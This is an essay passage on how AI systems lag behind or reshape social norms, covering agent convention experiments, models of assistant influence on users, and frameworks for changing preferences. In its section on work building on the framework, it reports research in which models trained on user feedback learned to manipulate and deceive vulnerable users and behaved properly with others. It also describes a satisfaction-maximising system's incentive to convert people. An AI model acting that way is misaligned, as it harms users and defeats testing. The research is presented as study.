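The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group started with. In Centola's experiment with people, about 25% was enough.

There are several reasons not to apply these results to people. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) note that the experimenters told the agents to maximise points, so the outcome follows largely from the scoring. They also cite later work by Flint and colleagues, in which every sufficiently large simulated group that agreed on a word chose the same one. Human groups in similar circumstances can end up with different customs, which is part of what makes a custom arbitrary.

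Copies of one model also start with the same preferences. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with twelve models, ten of which formed conventions. He attributes this mainly to the copies' shared preferences, although the copies negotiated more when each saw the names in a different order. One model stopped forming conventions when he reformatted its character description from a sentence to a table. He rated none of his findings as transferable to people.

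Groups that mix people and AI agents are a better guide to what may happen as agents join human conversations. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. Participants worked in random pairs and saw their partner's description after each round. The final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group when three members were AI agents, but 23% less alike when eight were. With 18 agents, they were again more alike than in the all-human group. The wording also changed, from a sitting rabbit in groups with few agents to triangles and squares in groups with many.

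The similarity in groups with 18 agents is partly an artefact, because 55% of the possible pairs are two agents and only 5% are two people. But the people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. These people also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with few agents did. As with the veil in Bicchieri's example, people can adopt a group's usage without endorsing it. The study used a single family of models, and a weaker version disrupted the groups much less.

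### Back into the training data

If AI has already changed the words and ratings that developers use for training, the next model will learn from the changed versions.

In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. A new algorithm trained on the revised answers would pick up some of the first one's bias.

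Ratings can have the same effect. Gu and colleagues argue that users rate agreeable answers highly, which trains models to be more agreeable, and that this gets users used to giving orders without meeting resistance. A personal assistant that remembers its user can create a smaller feedback loop, which Tomašev and colleagues have modelled mathematically.

An invented example shows how such a loop could create a norm. Suppose people open 55% of the emails they write themselves with "I hope you're well", and an AI that drafts a quarter of all emails always uses it. The overall share rises to 66%. If people keep their own habits, it stays there. If they copy what they receive, 66% of the emails they write themselves will soon open that way, and the overall share will reach 75%. By then, some recipients may find an email without the greeting curt, which would give people who never cared for it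 a reason to use it. A developer who collects these emails can't tell how many of the writers would have chosen the greeting without AI.

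## How far an AI system falls behind when norms move

The emails and ratings that a developer collects record what people thought at the time. By the time anyone uses the finished model, some of those people will have changed their minds. A system's *staleness* is the distance between the norms it has learned and the norms people hold when they use it. Staleness is easiest to calculate for a system that learns nothing after training.

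### A system that stops learning

For a norm that moves at a steady rate,

staleness = rate of norm change × age of the system's knowledge.

After two years, such a system would be about 4 points behind on a norm that moves as fast as approval of online dating did (1.9 points a year). It would be nearly 15 points behind on one that moves as fast as support for all-day school phone bans (7.3 points a year).

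A gap of 4 points often makes no difference. A chatbot that has learned that 56% of people approve of something should give the same advice if the true figure is 60%. But the gap matters when opinion is almost evenly divided. In June 2025, slightly more American adults opposed all-day phone bans than supported them, and a model trained on text up to that month could correctly tell a head teacher this. By May 2026, support had risen by 4 points and supporters outnumbered opponents, so the same answer would have been wrong.

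The formula fails when opinion reverses, as it did on phone calls in cars. A system with norms from 2000 would have been off by 30 points in 2002 but only 13 in 2006. A system that extended the early trend to correct for its age would have been off by 63 points by 2006.

A chatbot that can search the web may find polls newer than its training data. This helps it keep up with opinion on phone bans, which pollsters ask about every year, but helps less with how to turn down a wedding invitation, because nobody publishes yearly figures on that.

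### How often developers replace models and principles

OpenAI usually replaces its models within two years. According to its release notes, it removed GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and o3 on 26 August. The table shows how far a norm would have moved while each model was available. The last row is for a set of written principles.

| | Time in use | Change at 1.9 points a year | Change at 7.3 points a year |
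|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 6 months | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 16 months | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 21 months | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Anthropic's first constitution | 32 months | 5.1 | 19.5 |

A model is more out of date than this on its last day, because its training text was already some months old at launch. OpenAI also kept the retired models available to companies that build products on them, so people using those products may be talking to an older model without knowing it.

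A new version also doesn't necessarily bring newer norms. OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* now links to a guide for GPT-6.2. But many of the updates between launches concern style. A March 2026 update, for example, made fewer answers end with a teaser such as "If you want…".

Developers revise their written principles on a separate schedule. OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, at intervals of six weeks to eight months. Anthropic took longer to replace Claude's constitution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) dates the first version to May 2023 and its replacement to January 2026. The January version still appears to be current.

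Frequent revision doesn't show that a company is keeping up with norms. In March 2026 OpenAI said that changes to its Model Spec usually come from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in company policy, and new products. It didn't list changing social norms, though public feedback may reflect them. The latest revision, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

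Both documents also give little detail about what the norms are. The first Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Respect social norms and applicable law" under the objective of reflecting well on OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version has a new default on following relevant social norms, and connects this with care for the people affected. The reason for following norms has changed since 2024, but neither version has to be revised each time a particular norm changes, such as whether it is acceptable to use a phone at dinner.

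An instruction to follow current norms can't go out of date the way a list of norms can, but the model still needs information about what the current norms are, and most of that comes from its training data. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". Judgement should also cope better with change, but a model with excellent judgement may still give outdated advice if its information about manners is three years old.

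### An assistant that learns from its user

A personal assistant can keep learning after its training ends. Newsroom America reports that the October Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what its user wants. An assistant that does this well should fall less far behind changing norms. But Tomašev and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that such an assistant can cause its user to fall behind.

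Their mathematical model follows three positions, which all move over time:

- **V**, the values the user holds
- **M**, the assistant's picture of those values
- **E**, the values that would currently serve the user best in their social environment

Four numbers determine how the positions move at each step:

- **a**, how strongly the assistant influences the user
- **l**, how quickly the assistant learns from the user
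- **w**, how quickly the user adapts to the environment
- **v**, how far the environment drifts

Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength", but they define it as influence, so an assistant could serve its user well and still have a low *a*. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, the rules for one step are:

change in M = l × (V − M)

change in V = a × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

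change in E = v

Suppose we rate how acceptable it is to decline a wedding invitation by text message on a scale from 0 to 100. Society's position is 60, a guest's is 50, and her AI assistant estimates hers at 40 from her older messages. With the paper's default settings of *a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, society pulls her up by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the assistant pulls her down by 0.1 × 10 = 1. She ends the step at 49.5, further from society than before, while the assistant's estimate rises to 41. The assistant may have pulled her down just by drafting replies like the ones she used to send.

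If the environment keeps drifting at the same speed, the three positions eventually move together at fixed distances. We can work out those distances in two stages. The assistant's picture has to move by *v* at each step, so *l* × (V − M) = *v*, and the gap between user and assistant is *v*/*l*. The user also has to move by *v*. Society's pull must therefore supply that movement and also cancel the assistant's backward pull of *a* × *v*/*l*. This gives:

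user's lag behind the environment = (a + l)v / (l w)

assistant's lag behind the environment = (a + l + w)v / (l w)

Without AI influence, a user's lag is *v*/*w*. The assistant multiplies that lag by 1 + *a*/*l*, where *a* is how strongly it influences the user and *l* is how fast it learns from them. With the default settings, *a* and *l* are equal, so the user's lag doubles from 20*v* to 40*v*. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the lag would be 24*v*.

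Tomašev and colleagues do not say how long a step lasts, so the table below uses step lengths of a month and a week. It assumes a norm that moves 1.9 points a year and treats the average user's position as if it were a survey percentage.

| | Lag | Points, if a step is a month | Points, if a step is a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| User without AI influence | 20v | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| User with an assistant | 40v | 6.3 | 1.5 |
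| Assistant | 50v | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Gap between user and assistant | 10v | 1.6 | 0.4 |

These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has fitted *a*, *l* or *w* to data, and the choice between a month and a week changes every result by a factor of more than four. If *a* were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the assistant would increase the user's lag by only a tenth.

The last row shows the gap between user and assistant, the only distance the user can easily notice. This gap does not depend on *a*. A more influential assistant therefore seems to fit the user just as well, even though it leaves both of them further behind society. In the model, people use an assistant less when it fits them badly, so they keep relying on one that has fallen behind along with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

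Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, makes the trap worse by hiding the gap. In the model's default settings, where values run from −1 to 1, people would use an assistant 29% of the time if its values were half a unit from theirs. If sycophancy hid nine-tenths of that gap's effect, they would use it 88% of the time.

### After a sudden change

Norms can also change suddenly, as they did with masks in 2020. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Their values had 60 dimensions, 40 shared by the whole society and 20 specific to local groups. The researchers moved the environment by 0.8 units in a random direction and counted the steps until users' average *utility*, a score for how well their values fit the environment, returned to 90% of its earlier level.

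Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had (*a*), and much longer when influential assistants learned slowly (*a* above 0.25 and *l* below 0.1). In a harsher test, the researchers moved the environment by 1.5 units at step 30 and ended the test at step 150. Users with *a* = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with *a* = 0.5 remained far from the environment and kept using their assistants heavily.

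Tomašev and colleagues describe this as *value lock-in*, a state in which values stop changing because a system keeps pulling people back to earlier ones. But they prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in their basic model. We can use their equations to estimate how much of the gap would remain 120 steps after a shock, when the harsher test ended. For one user and assistant, with the other settings at their defaults, about 6% would remain at *a* = 0.1 and about 37% at *a* = 0.5, compared with less than 1% without AI influence.

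The strongly influenced users were probably still recovering, very slowly, when the simulation stopped. If a step is a month, 120 steps are ten years, which is long enough to do real harm, but this is a delay rather than the permanent state that "lock-in" suggests.

The same is true when norms drift steadily. Users with assistants trail further behind, but once the gaps are constant, their values change at the same rate as everyone else's.

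### When society waits for its users

Change itself slows down only if the environment depends on users. In an extension of the model, Tomašev and colleagues let the environment move towards the average user at a rate *k*, as when a school rewrites its rules to suit parents. An outside push, such as a new technology, still moves the environment forward. The final speed is

speed of change = outside push / (1 + (k/w)(1 + a/l)).

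Users trail behind the environment, so their average position holds it back, and assistants strengthen this effect by making users trail further. With *k* = 0.05 and the other defaults, AI influence slows norms from half the speed of the outside push to a third. A norm that would have moved 1.9 points a year moves about 1.3. The paper calls this "double stagnation" because users fall behind a society that is itself slowing down.

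This slowdown would be hard to detect by measuring staleness. With monthly steps, the norm would move a third more slowly, but the average user would be 4.2 points behind society instead of 3.2, a difference few surveys could detect.

The extension assumes that the environment always changes first and users follow. Bans on phones in class don't fit, because most states seem to have passed them only after the public supported the idea. When public opinion changes before the rules do, responsive institutions should speed up change. Assistants that hold users back could still slow it, but the formula doesn't describe that case.

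### An assistant that lets go

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user is far from the environment and restore it once the user has caught up. They simulated a sudden change with the assistant's influence, *a*, set to 0.8. A user whose assistant kept that level of influence stayed near the old values, while one whose assistant reduced it adapted.

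Temporarily reducing the assistant's influence on the user was not enough, because its model of the user stayed near the old norm. When its influence returned, it pulled the user back toward that norm again. This reduction worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change.

A real assistant would have to know how far its user is from the "environment", which nobody can observe directly. The paper acknowledges that developers would need some substitute signal. Polls are a poor one, since even Pew's questions about phone bans are eight to twelve months apart, and few norms are polled that often. The assistant would also have to distinguish a user who hasn't noticed that society has changed from one who has noticed and disagrees.

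Learning faster at all times avoids this problem, because it requires information only about the user. But an assistant that revises its picture of someone after every conversation may mistake a bad mood for a change of values, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

### Does AI pull people only towards their past?

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the environment is always right. Users lose utility whenever they differ from it, so anything that slows their adaptation does harm by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the erosion of human rights as an example of a change that people would be better off resisting. If the environment is moving in a bad direction, the equations for lag still hold, but a longer lag could be a benefit.

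The model's other assumption is that an assistant pulls its user only towards the user's own earlier values, which follows from defining M as a running average of what the user has valued so far. But the writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested moved people towards whichever side the researchers had chosen, and the chatbot in the study by Costello and colleagues moved people away from conspiracy theories they had believed for some time. Tomašev and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that AI influences its users, but neither shows an assistant holding someone to their earlier views.

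An appendix to the paper comes closer to these experiments by adding a fixed set of values, C, that a developer has written down. The assistant's picture moves partly towards C and partly towards the user. If the two pulls are equal and society has stopped changing, the user settles halfway between society and C under the default settings, and stays there. This is much closer to lock-in than anything in the basic model, where an assistant with a perfect memory of its user eventually catches up.

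The appendix also considers two groups whose own environments are at +1 and −1, with C at zero. Under the same settings, the groups would settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never spoke to each other, so half the difference between them would disappear. If they also influenced each other at the default strength, they would settle at +0.25 and −0.25.

C, the point the developer has chosen, can be ahead of public opinion. The developer would then speed up the change in its users' norms, at least until they passed C. Companies also revise their principles, so C moves in jumps, and Anthropic's moved once in 32 months. How much this matters depends on how specific the principles are, since a value such as honesty does not determine most table manners.

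AI may also distort values in ways neither the user nor the developer intended. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports simulations in which language models played people with assigned values and talked to one another repeatedly. By the stricter measure of drift, only 1.9% of the characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model, did. Yet the mix of values in the simulated society differed systematically from the assigned mix. The drift measure compares each character's whole history with its first two conversations, so it can miss a distortion present from the start. The paper does not claim that real societies change this way.

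*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a different account of lock-in, in which a feedback loop between people and AI systems continues until a whole population agrees on something false. The study found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in real-world data after OpenAI released new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or changed what people used them for. If the hypothesis is right, replacing models more often may keep them more current, but each new model can also move millions of people in the same direction at once.

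Tomašev and colleagues also keep the same people in their simulations throughout. In a real population, new young adults keep joining, and their assistants have no record of what they thought ten years ago. Cohort replacement would therefore keep moving norms, whatever effect assistants have on everyone else. But until an assistant has information about a new user, it relies on what its developer trained into it, so for young people the age of the model may matter more than the assistant's memory.

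### Faster norms and slower users

AI could speed up changes in norms and slow people's adaptation to them. AI makes new acts possible and gives the same advice to millions of people, which may increase *v*. A personal assistant that remembers its user's old opinions may increase *a*. In the basic model, the two effects multiply. If AI doubled the speed of the environment and *a* equalled *l*, the user's lag would be four times as large as without AI. For a norm that moved 1.9 points a year before AI, modelled in monthly steps, the lag would grow from 3.2 to 12.7 points.

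In the extension, where society depends on its users, the two effects work against each other. With *k* = 0.05 and the other defaults, AI would have to increase the outside push by half to keep norms moving at their old speed. Surveys would then show the same rate of change as before, and a pollster might conclude that AI had made no difference.

The balance probably varies by norm. An assistant can hold someone to an old opinion only if they have expressed one. It may have years of messages showing how its user writes to her in-laws, but little about whether she minds AI-written condolence letters, since she may never have considered the question. Personal assistants therefore probably slow change in long-established norms more than in norms about AI itself.

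A company could test for this by switching off the memory feature for a random half of willing users, then regularly asking both groups about norms that are changing. If Tomašev and colleagues are right, people whose assistants remember them will trail the others. If both groups move towards the positions the model tends to favour, the developer's influence matters more than the user's past. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points in a single survey takes nearly 4,000 people in each group, and with monthly steps the difference would take several years to grow that large.

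## Which norm changes an AI system should follow

Developers could keep their models mostly current with social norms by updating them more often. That would be an improvement only if AI systems should follow every change in norms, and some of the earlier cases suggest they should not.

In 2015, an AI system that learned its norms from what pupils did would probably have treated phones in class as normal, since pupils brought them whatever adults thought. By 2026 most states had banned them, and the same method would have led to the opposite conclusion. The system would have been up to date both times, but it could not have determined whether adults had learned something about phones in the meantime, had objected all along, or had spread a panic among themselves.

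In 2010, public home towns became much more common on Facebook profiles because Facebook had changed a default setting. An AI system that tracked those profiles would have mistaken the change for growing openness. Retraining the system every month would have made this error worse, because the system would have learned from the change before many users had noticed it.

### Scoring an assistant on satisfaction

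Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences change and the system itself can change them. In one of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food but later asks it for fast food, and the assistant can't obey both instructions.

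Developers often train a system to maximise a *reward function*, a formula that scores its actions by what a person wants, and usually assume the formula stays the same. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in a framework they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action that can change both the state of the world and the person's frame of mind. Each frame of mind has its own reward function, so an action can score well with someone today and badly with them next year. If no course of action is best by all of these functions, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which functions count.

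If an AI system scores each action by how the person feels about it at the time, it can raise its score by changing the person's values. Suppose a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which always scores zero. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. Ten showings therefore total +800, and the total is positive from the third showing onwards. The original Bob would have rated the same ten showings at −1,000 in total.

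Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who can move from one frame of mind to another but cannot return. A system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to convert such a person if it can keep the converted person more satisfied on average than the original one. A writing assistant could gain in the same way by talking its users out of their scruples. Retraining the system frequently would not help, because by the time it is retrained, the converted Bob is asking for more conspiracy theories.

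They compared eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays |
| Final | The person at the end | Any influence that lasts can pay, even in a single round |
| Initial | The person at the start | The system may hold people to old views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | The system can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
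| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

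All eight either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. Even following someone's original wishes is unsafe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step at −10.

A cleverer formula probably won't solve this problem. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, all the scores can stay the same, yet most people would approve of the influence. The two cases differ in how the person's preferences changed and what they changed to, and the scores don't capture either. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem either.

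### Work that builds on the framework

Bob is a toy example, but the incentive also appears in trained language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A test on 50 random users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or harder for a model to tell apart.

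Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes its test. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and want to limit it. They sketch a system that maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to constraints on how it does so. One limits the conflict the system may create between a person's layers of preference, such as an urge to buy something and a commitment to saving. Another limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end.

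The constraint on looking back has the same weakness as the "final" notion in the table, because a converted Bob would look back with approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Their proposal depends mostly on those limits, which require someone to decide which influence counts as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society. Tomašev and colleagues address change at that scale, but they assume in their lag model that the social environment is always right. A developer can't use either approach to determine whether a particular change in norms is an improvement.

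### Changes of mind and noise

Some apparent changes in what people want are not real changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney in *Moral Change or Noise?*. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

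The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions. If they were less careful than those who stayed, the true rate of reversal is higher. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had already measured such reversals in smaller groups in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*.

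The researchers then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weighting of the features were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only five points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual models did. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed after training.

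The reversals followed a pattern, which suggests they were not just noise. People were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide. Many participants also came to rely more on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

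*DRACULA* (2026), a study of AI systems that write research reports, shows how much users' reasons can add to a record of their choices. One user wanted a report to open with definitions of fall detection because this was "perfect for their audience". The same user later rejected the idea because they "already know what a fall is". The user had pictured sharing the report the first time and reading it the second. Without the reasons, the two choices would look contradictory, although only the setting had changed.

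Noise in survey answers matters less to a developer who wants to know a whole society's norms, because it tends to hide change rather than create it. Suppose everyone gives an answer contrary to their settled view 10% of the time. If true support for a norm rises from 50% to 60%, a survey will show a rise from 50% to 58%. As long as the error rate stays the same, these errors cannot produce a trend by themselves. A personal assistant learns from only one user, so it could mistake that user's bad week for a change in their norms.

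Keswani and colleagues measured changes over days, using imaginary patients and participants with no medical role. Norms about phones or dating changed over years, and most of those shifts were too large to be noise. The difficulty with these norms is deciding whether an AI system should follow a real change.

### A condolence note

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to draft a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. Should the assistant suggest telling the colleague that AI wrote it? Few people had reason to ask whether a person had written a letter of sympathy until millions were using AI to write. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the distinction between human and AI authorship to argue that any fixed set of values will misfit situations that AI itself creates.

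The simplest standard is to follow what most people currently do. The developer doesn't have to make any moral judgement, and the assistant's behavior changes automatically as society does. If most senders don't mention using AI, the assistant would not raise the subject.

A recipient who doesn't know that AI wrote a note cannot object to its use, so silence about using AI could become standard practice without anyone having accepted it. Cawley reported that many people would keep quiet about their own use of AI but want others to disclose theirs. An assistant that copied their practice would spread behaviour that they disapprove of in others.

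It would be better to count how many people approve of a practice than how many follow it, but a majority can still overlook the people it harms. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that causes harm because it was trained on the majority view of raters who are mostly insensitive to some form of discrimination. They suggest giving more weight to the people a practice affects most. Here that means the recently bereaved, who would be a small minority in any general survey.

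### What people would endorse on reflection

An assistant could instead follow the norms people would support if they were better informed and had thought about the matter. This works well in the Facebook case, since some students would presumably have hidden their home towns again if someone had explained the new default. With the condolence note, the assistant might ask the sender to imagine the woman finding out. If the thought embarrasses him, he has learned something about his view of disclosure.

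The most ambitious version is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Leibo and colleagues object that this treats moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding that enough thought would clear up. One mourner may value a condolence note because a friend struggled over it, while another just wants comforting words. Neither is mistaken, so there is no reason to expect them to agree after reflection.

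Reflection may not settle the matter for a single person either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can drift, or change because they choose a new way of life, without becoming better informed. If the sender minds undisclosed AI notes this year but not in five years, he may have reflected carefully both times. An assistant would also have to guess the result of this reflection, and the user would find it hard to dispute a confident wrong guess.

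### Changes that AI did not cause

Experiments have shown that AI can shift people's opinions, so a developer might decide to discount any change in norms that AI produced. If people stop minding undisclosed AI-written notes because their assistants keep drafting them without comment, the next model should not treat this as permission to do the same. The notion of "natural shifts" applies the same idea to one person.

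The developer needs to know what people would have thought without AI, which Carroll and colleagues concede is difficult to establish. For the condolence note, the question is close to meaningless, because without AI there would be no AI-written notes to have an opinion about. Comparisons with older customs conflict. A printed card contains a stranger's verse, but the recipient can see that. When a secretary composed a letter for her employer to sign, the recipient couldn't tell from the letter that someone else had written it.

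Discounting AI's influence would also exclude its good effects. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose whole purpose may be to change people. If assistants persuaded many senders to be more open about using AI, a strict version of this standard would require developers to ignore that change too.

A weaker version is more practical. Developers could look for changes in opinion that are concentrated among heavy users, or that begin just after a product redesign, and investigate these changes before training on them. That wouldn't prove that AI had caused a change, or that the change was bad, but it might have caught the Facebook error. This check will become harder as AI use spreads and fewer people remain for comparison.

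### The norms of the role and setting

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align each AI system with standards that suit its role, rather than with preferences. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a *good assistant*. Such an assistant does not presume to know what its user values, leaves hard choices to the user, and lets the user's values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help its user harm someone.

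Leibo and colleagues put more weight on the setting. They want many specialised systems instead of one that speaks everywhere like a customer-service representative. Each community would keep its own sense of what is appropriate. The systems would use far more information about the situation, such as the day's news and the social roles of the people involved, and would keep learning as the culture changed.

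This standard gives the most usable advice about the condolence note, but the assistant would need to know who is writing to whom. If the note is a formal letter from a large company, the woman probably doesn't expect the director to have written it, and disclosure would add little. If it is from a close friend, the assistant could mention that some people would mind getting a note he hadn't written himself, offer to help him write his own version, and leave the decision to him. It could also decline to add a line claiming he had sat up all night searching for the right words.

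However, the norms of a role or setting can be unjust. Leibo and colleagues call this "pathological appropriateness", and their starkest example is slavery, which many people once considered appropriate. They also cite Babcock and colleagues (2017), who found that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, and agree more often. An assistant that had learned an office's habits might suggest that a woman organise the condolence card.

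Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow for criticism of such norms, but someone has to define the ideal of a good assistant. The role is also new. People have had centuries to work out what a good doctor or secretary owes to others, but only a few years to do so for a chatbot that writes letters.

### A public decision

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards an AI system follows. The participants need rules that each of them has reason to accept, but they don't need to share values or agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Leibo and colleagues likewise think that societies hold together through ways of resolving conflict, such as courts and legislatures, rather than through a hidden goal that everyone shares.

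School phone laws show the appeal of this approach. Pupils, parents and teachers wanted different things, and data on how pupils used their phones could not have settled whose wishes should prevail. A legislature could decide, and voters can hold it responsible for the result. AI may also make wider consultation easier. Leibo and colleagues describe a system by Tessler and colleagues (2024) in which a language model drafted a statement of a group's views and revised it in response to members' criticisms.

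No legislature will debate condolence notes, so a public process could at most set a general rule, such as that assistants must not help users lie about who wrote a personal message. Someone would still have to decide how the rule applies to a sender who doesn't say who wrote the note. And if bereaved people were left out of the discussion, the rule might suit senders better than recipients.

Agreement may also come too late or not at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could then follow the norms people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This takes much less effort than real negotiation, but it returns the decision to whoever predicts the outcome, most likely the developer. They add that people who disagree can often use different systems, provided this imposes no serious costs on others. That works for the tone of a chatbot's jokes, but less well for a note written with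 an assistant, because the recipient has no say in which assistant the sender uses.

A public process also has the problem that Carroll and colleagues identified, because AI may already have influenced the participants' opinions. But real negotiation at least requires people to give reasons and hear from those who disagree, unlike a count of current practice or a satisfaction score.

A developer that has to release a model next month could combine several of these standards. It could use the norms of the role and setting for everyday advice, treat publicly agreed rules as limits, and wait to follow a sudden shift in behaviour until someone has asked the people affected whether they approve. Waiting would leave the model out of date, but usually only slightly.
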